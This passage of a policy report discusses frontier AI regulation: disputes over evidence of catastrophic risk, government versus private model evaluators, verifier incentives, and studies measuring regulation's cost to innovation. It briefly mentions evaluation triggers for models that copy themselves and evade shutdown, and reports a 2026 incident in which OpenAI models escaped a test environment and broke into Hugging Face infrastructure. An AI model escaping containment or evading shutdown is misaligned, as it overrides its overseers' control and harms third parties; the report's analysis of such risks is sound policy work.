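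They disagree about what capability scores mean. All of them expected models to match human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but *Normal Technology* argues that such tests are poor evidence that AI can do the corresponding job. The group was still working on measures that would show which of the two futures they described was arriving.

Opponents can use their disagreement to make a deal. Suppose a law would impose $10 billion of extra precautions on the industry, but only if evaluators find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Someone who shares the sceptics' 1% forecast would put the expected cost at $100 million. Someone who shares the worried group's 25% forecast would see a one-in-four chance of getting the precautions. Both sides may find the terms attractive because they disagree about how likely that finding is.

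Such a trigger has to be hard to manipulate, because a developer facing a $10 billion bill will want the test to come out negative. It also has to leave enough time to act. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, and precautions that take two years to prepare are little help if the trigger is met only when the danger is already present.

### Does asking for evidence delay action?

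Many people who want lighter rules say that policy should rest on evidence and that catastrophic AI risk is still speculative. Their concern is reasonable, because a rule based on a mistaken idea of the danger can burden companies without protecting anyone, and a poor test can make the public feel safer than it is.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They compare the demand for evidence to rhetoric from the tobacco debate around 1965 and the fossil fuel debate around 1985, which helped those industries play down the urgency of acting and delay regulation. In their view, the first goal of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. They list 15 policies for doing this and find that the US, the EU, China and four other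 countries could all do more.

Others have accused Congress of studying AI instead of acting. The Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that diverted momentum into a closed process dominated by companies.

Some supporters of evidence-based policy want much the same information as Casper and colleagues. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, who led California's expert group, co-wrote "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", a 2025 *Science* article with 20 authors that *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites. The three had already called for outside assessment in their California report, so the two camps can probably agree on laws that produce evidence, such as SB 53.

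It is harder to agree on what to do before the evidence arrives. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority, or put off preparing for dangers that are not immediate. This argument is stronger for catastrophic risks than for most others, because the 3/n calculation shows that direct evidence of safety would take generations to collect, so demanding that kind of proof means, in practice, doing nothing.

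A demand for capability results is more reasonable, because evaluators can produce them in weeks or months. Asking sceptics which result would be enough, and whether they support the testing needed to get it, can help distinguish those who are sincere from those who are stalling. The sceptics in the forecasting project gave numerical answers to the first question. A company is harder to believe if it calls the risk unproven while resisting outside testing.

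### Who should do the measuring

AISI, a government institute, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. A government body doesn't depend on fees from developers, and it can use expertise that private firms lack. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, reviewed the design of Zero Energy. Khan adds that US agencies have classified intelligence and specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a government might also test their models faster and more independently than a private testing industry, which doesn't yet exist.

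But the US government would need staff who now work for the developers, better testing methods and access to the models. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies. That would produce the methods sooner, but it would let the companies help design the tests for their own models. Sharing classified information with evaluators would require clearances and new arrangements between agencies. Companies may fear a politically motivated result, while safety groups may fear that an administration opposed to regulation will leave CAISI without staff.

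Auditors could start soonest, because checking whether a company did what it promised is a familiar job. Companies can prepare for audits, and the public learns whether they keep their published commitments. Audits suit a law like California's, but they do little about a framework that is too weak, and auditors paid by developers still have a reason to be lenient.

Under a system of licensed private verifiers, the government sets the goals and private organisations judge whether a developer's safeguards meet them. The July FRONTIER Act took this approach for the largest developers. Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill. In it, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than legislation. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".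 Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought outside evaluation would also give the government more insight into how companies use their models internally.

Some versions of the idea would reward approval with a safe harbour. Lawmakers could offer industry that safe harbour instead of preemption, so that states would keep their powers.

However, it is difficult to hold verifiers accountable for outcomes when disasters are rare. Suppose a strict verifier approves ten models that each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careless one approves ten that each have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record, but the careless one still has a 61% chance. Developers could choose the careless verifier for years before anyone had proof that its approvals were less reliable.

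A voluntary safe harbour could also appeal most to riskier companies. A company with a 0.1% yearly chance of having to pay $50 billion in damages has an expected liability of $50 million a year, so it gains by paying a verifier $20 million for protection. A company with a tenth of the risk expects to pay only $5 million and would do better without the verifier. Once the riskier company has approval, it has less reason to take precautions that the verifier didn't ask for.

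Lawmakers could reduce these problems by making verification compulsory, having the regulator assign verifiers, and cancelling the safe harbour for any developer that conceals a result. The regulator could also repeat a random sample of each verifier's tests, or give verifiers a model with a known flaw to see whether they find it. The regulator would need experts who can run the tests themselves to do this, so private verifiers could take over much of a government institute's work but not replace it.

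## Can both sides accept a measure of the cost to innovation?

Showing that AI rules hamper innovation is just as hard as showing that AI is dangerous, and opponents of the rules often say the evidence of danger is weak. If a law stops someone from founding a company, there may be nothing to observe, as when a law prevents a disaster. However, some costs do leave records, and economists have tried to estimate others.

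### What "hampering innovation" can mean

| Possible cost | What people can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Staff hours, audit fees | How much of the work the company would have done anyway |
| Delayed releases | Planned and actual dates | Whether the planned date was realistic |
| Fewer new firms | The number of new companies and products | Who would have started one without the law |
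| Less investment | Money that companies raise and spend | What investors would otherwise have paid |
| Relocation | A move to another state or country | The reason for the move |
| Research not done | Projects that a company cancels | Ideas that nobody pursued |

Compliance costs and delays are the easiest to measure. When a company relocates, as Palantir did from Colorado, the reason is hard to establish. Investment figures are also ambiguous. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). California's frontier law had been in force for more than ten months by then, so it hadn't deterred investors from backing leading developers. But nobody knows whether smaller companies would have raised more without it.

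### Apps and the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

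The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so the new apps that were never released may matter more. Later generations of apps attracted 45.3% less usage, relative to the number of Android users, which is almost as large as the fall in new apps. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. These figures suggest that developers could not predict success very well. If they could, higher costs would have discouraged mainly the bad ideas, but many future hits were lost too. The researchers estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps.

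These figures are reliable only if GDPR caused the changes. The researchers looked for a region that the law had not affected but could not find one. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. The share in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The law may have affected developers everywhere, since it covers any company that handles EU residents' data. But the numbers would look similar if something else had caused the apps to disappear.

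Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) attribute the fall in apps to Google, which was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about that time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, about eight weeks before GDPR took effect, and it is unlikely that so many developers independently quit at once. The number of apps in Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, did not fall in the same way.

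Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts, were almost twice as likely as other apps to disappear within a quarter. Apps that disappeared had also had fewer updates. But Google was removing outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could explain both patterns. Google's removals may not explain everything, since its rule on outdated apps dates from late 2018, after much of the decline, according to one of the Oxford group's own references.

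The evidence on new apps is stronger. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no direct effect. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in 11 had decided because of GDPR not to launch an app they had already developed, and one in seven had withdrawn one. The survey left out developers who had gone out of business. GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, though perhaps by much less than 47%.

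GDPR applied to developers of every size, while California's and New York's frontier laws impose their main duties on about five companies. Colorado's law on automated decisions has no exemption for small firms, so it is more likely to discourage newcomers in this way.

### French firms just below 50 employees

An exemption for small firms can also reduce innovation, because it gives them a reason to stay small. A French company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied how this threshold affected patents at 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007.

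Larger firms are generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with one drops just below 50 employees, in what the researchers call an "innovation valley". Because firms near the threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons, the researchers also looked at changes in foreign demand for each firm's products. Firms usually patented more when demand grew, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, which is better evidence that the threshold itself discouraged them.

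The researchers estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms innovating less once they reach a certain size.

Suppose a firm with 49 employees makes a profit of €1 million a year. A small improvement would raise its profit by 1% but require a fiftieth employee. After the 2.6% "tax", the firm would be left with about €984,000, so it is better off without the improvement. An invention that raised profit by 20% would still be worthwhile, because it would leave the firm with about €1.17 million. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that patents fell for incremental inventions but not for important ones.

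The comparison of firms near the threshold is more convincing than the 5.7% figure, which depends on a model of the whole economy. Patents also miss many innovations, and only 4,084 of the firms filed any. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that other research on labour rules disagrees. For example, one study of multinational companies found that job protection reduced radical but not incremental innovation.

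### What the threshold study implies for AI laws

California and New York impose their full duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose these duties cost $10 million a year and a company earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. A company that grows from $495 million to $505 million would make $2 million more in profit but pay $10 million to comply. It would need about $50 million in extra revenue to break even. A slow-growing company might therefore stay below the threshold, while one that expects to double its revenue would have little reason to.

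Developers can avoid a computing threshold by staying just below it. If a law covers training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, a company can plan a run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ and probably lose little capability. This would distort research and also weaken the law's safety benefits. A regulator could look for an unusual number of models just below the threshold, but only if developers also had to report smaller training runs.

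Lawmakers can reduce the problem by adding duties gradually, as the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act did. Its strictest checks cover only companies with more than $5 billion in annual revenue, so even if those checks cost $30 million a year, that would be at most 0.6% of a company's revenue. But some dangerous models would get less scrutiny because their developers are small.

### Can rules lead to more innovation?

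Porter and van der Linde argued in 1995 that some regulations, including environmental ones, can increase innovation. A company that has to cut pollution may discover that it was wasting materials, or develop a cleaner process it can sell to others. The history of American appliance standards partly fits this idea, since the largest efficiency gains came around the dates of new standards.

But rules may redirect research without increasing the total. An engineer working on a refrigerator's efficiency is not working on its other features. Aghion and colleagues found that the French threshold shifted innovation towards labour-saving automation, presumably because a firm that automates can grow without hiring. Frontier AI rules would probably shift research towards security, testing and monitoring. Whether this shift is a cost depends on whether safety research counts as innovation, which the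 two sides should settle before they argue about numbers.

### What safety rules cost a frontier developer

Published estimates give little information about what safety frameworks, audits and incident reports cost a frontier developer. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, asked language models to estimate compliance costs. The models often gave figures similar to official ones, but with higher continuing costs. AEI later used a similar method to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act.

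Rinehart (2025) also used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. Language models can list the tasks a law requires, but they have no invoices or time sheets to check their estimates against. They may also repeat assumptions from earlier writing on compliance costs.

Other figures come from rules that are even less like frontier safety laws. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, says that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules will cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year each. That is a real burden for a coffee shop, but it does not measure what a frontier safety law costs OpenAI.

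Still, a rough comparison is possible. The FRONTIER Act's top group spends at least $10 billion on development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. The high estimate for AB 1018 is $600,000 a year, about 0.02% of that. Frontier audits would probably cost more, but at 50 times that estimate they would cost $30 million a year, or about 0.9% of development spending.

| Developer | Annual development spending | $30 million in compliance costs, as a share |
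|---|---|---|
| Top group in the FRONTIER Act | $3.3 billion | 0.9% |
| Lower threshold for outside checks | $333 million | 9% |
| Startup that spends only on one training run | $150 million | 20% |

The $30 million figure is only an assumption, and a smaller developer might need less work to comply. But if most of the cost is fixed, Andreessen Horowitz's worry about startups is reasonable.

These figures also leave out the cost of following different rules in different places. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* argues that differing state laws push companies to either apply the strictest rules everywhere or offer different products in different states. This could cost more than the paperwork, although the California and New York frontier laws are mostly the same.

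### What the delays of 2026 show

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Dario Amodei said that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models' abilities to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If each employee costs the company $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the company moved over $100 million of staff time a year, more than the compliance costs assumed above.

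Anthropic's delay had little effect on the overall pace of AI development, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic continued its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and may train a better model in January than they could have in November.

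In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei nevertheless considers six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A delay can therefore hurt one company's competitive position while hardly slowing the field. If every developer waited six weeks, none would lose ground to the others, so companies may prefer a common rule to acting alone.

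A small delay to dangerous capabilities would reassure someone worried about innovation but disappoint someone who wants more time to prepare. Lifland supports a much longer slowdown. A short delay could still reduce risk if Anthropic uses it to fix serious weaknesses, but Lifland's estimate does not measure that benefit.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly because Amodei announced several other measures and proposals in the same essay.

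Anthropic also chose when to delay, and did so soon after raising $81 billion. The same delay could do more harm to a company that was behind its competitors or short of money. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had made other temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Predictable delays would also be easier to study, because companies could not delay only when it was convenient.

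### Why the full cost could be higher

The best argument for a higher estimate of the cost to innovation is that the data omit companies that were discouraged from forming. Janßen and colleagues found that the success of new products in the app market was hard to predict. If AI startups are similarly unpredictable, discouraging ten of them could eliminate an important company even if the other nine would have failed. Even a startup below the revenue threshold may find it harder to raise money if investors expect it to face large costs later.

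Developers who let anyone download their models could face an even larger burden, because they cannot monitor users or withdraw a model afterwards. A rule that requires these precautions may add some work for OpenAI but effectively forbid another company from publishing its model. An estimate of staff hours would not include this effect, or the loss to researchers and small businesses that would have built on the model. But the inability to withdraw a dangerous model is also a reason to be stricter before its release.

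Foreign competition could turn a short delay into a permanent loss. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help with AI research. A delay of 126 days, about four months, would equal between a third and two-thirds of the US lead. Chinese developers might slow down too if they depend on copying American advances, but the US government cannot count on that.

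Delays also postpone benefits. Amodei says he joined the field partly because he expected AI to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. If he is right, a delay could mean that some patients die before a treatment reaches them, and no company's accounts would include those deaths.

### Accidents can cost innovation too

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The accident therefore interrupted development, a cost that companies usually blame on regulation.

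Suppose a precaution delays a developer by three days a year, and an accident would force the developer to pause for 60 days. On average, the precaution saves more time than it takes if it lowers the yearly chance of such an accident by more than 5 percentage points (3 ÷ 60). This counts only the developer's lost time. Hugging Face also had to deal with the breach, and incidents like it led members of Congress to propose stricter rules for the whole industry. A larger accident could lead to a much longer halt.

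One pause does not show that accidents generally delay innovation more than rules do. Some rules would not prevent accidents, and companies already have a reason to avoid accidents that interrupt their own work. But they have less reason to prevent harm to other companies, or to protect the industry's reputation at their own expense. A fair estimate of a rule's effect on innovation has to include the delays it prevents as well as those it causes.

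### What data a law could require

The Oxford researchers concluded that GDPR's effect on apps would be nearly impossible to separate from Google's without more data from the company. Lawmakers could avoid this problem with AI by requiring developers to start keeping records before the main duties begin. The most useful would be:

- **Compliance work:** staff hours and outside fees for each duty, including what the company already spent on similar work before the law.
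- **Dates:** when the company planned to train, use and release each model, when it actually did so, and the reason for any delay.
- **Smaller training runs:** basic facts about models somewhat below the legal threshold, to show whether companies are avoiding it.
- **Cancelled projects:** a confidential yearly survey of developers, including exempt startups and companies that have closed or moved.
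- **Withdrawn models:** when a developer or hosting platform removes a model, and whether the reason was a law, a safety problem or poor sales.
- **Accidents:** how long each one stopped training or other work, and what it cost outsiders.

Companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it for every late release, so they should file their planned release dates before safety testing starts. A regulator could check a sample of time sheets and invoices. Companies would reasonably want to keep their release plans secret, so a statistics agency could give only approved researchers access and publish only totals. Startups that are exempt should have to report only a few facts, because more reporting would add to the burden being measured.

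Researchers would also need enough companies to compare. The French study had more than 180,000 firms, whereas a frontier law may cover five, all affected by the same competitors and news. Lawmakers could split smaller developers into two groups and draw lots to decide which group starts audits a year earlier. If the groups then released models at similar rates, companies would find it harder to claim that audits cause long delays, although researchers could still miss a small difference. For the largest developers, researchers would probably learn more from the dates and reasons for individual delays than from statistics.

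Both sides could agree in advance on how the results would affect the rules. For instance, a law could require a review if outside testing delays releases by more than 30 days on average, or if compliance takes more than 2% of development spending. The regulator would then have to simplify the tests or explain why the extra safety justifies the delay or expense. Safety groups could accept this more easily if the tests continued during the review, because otherwise a company could avoid them by working slowly.
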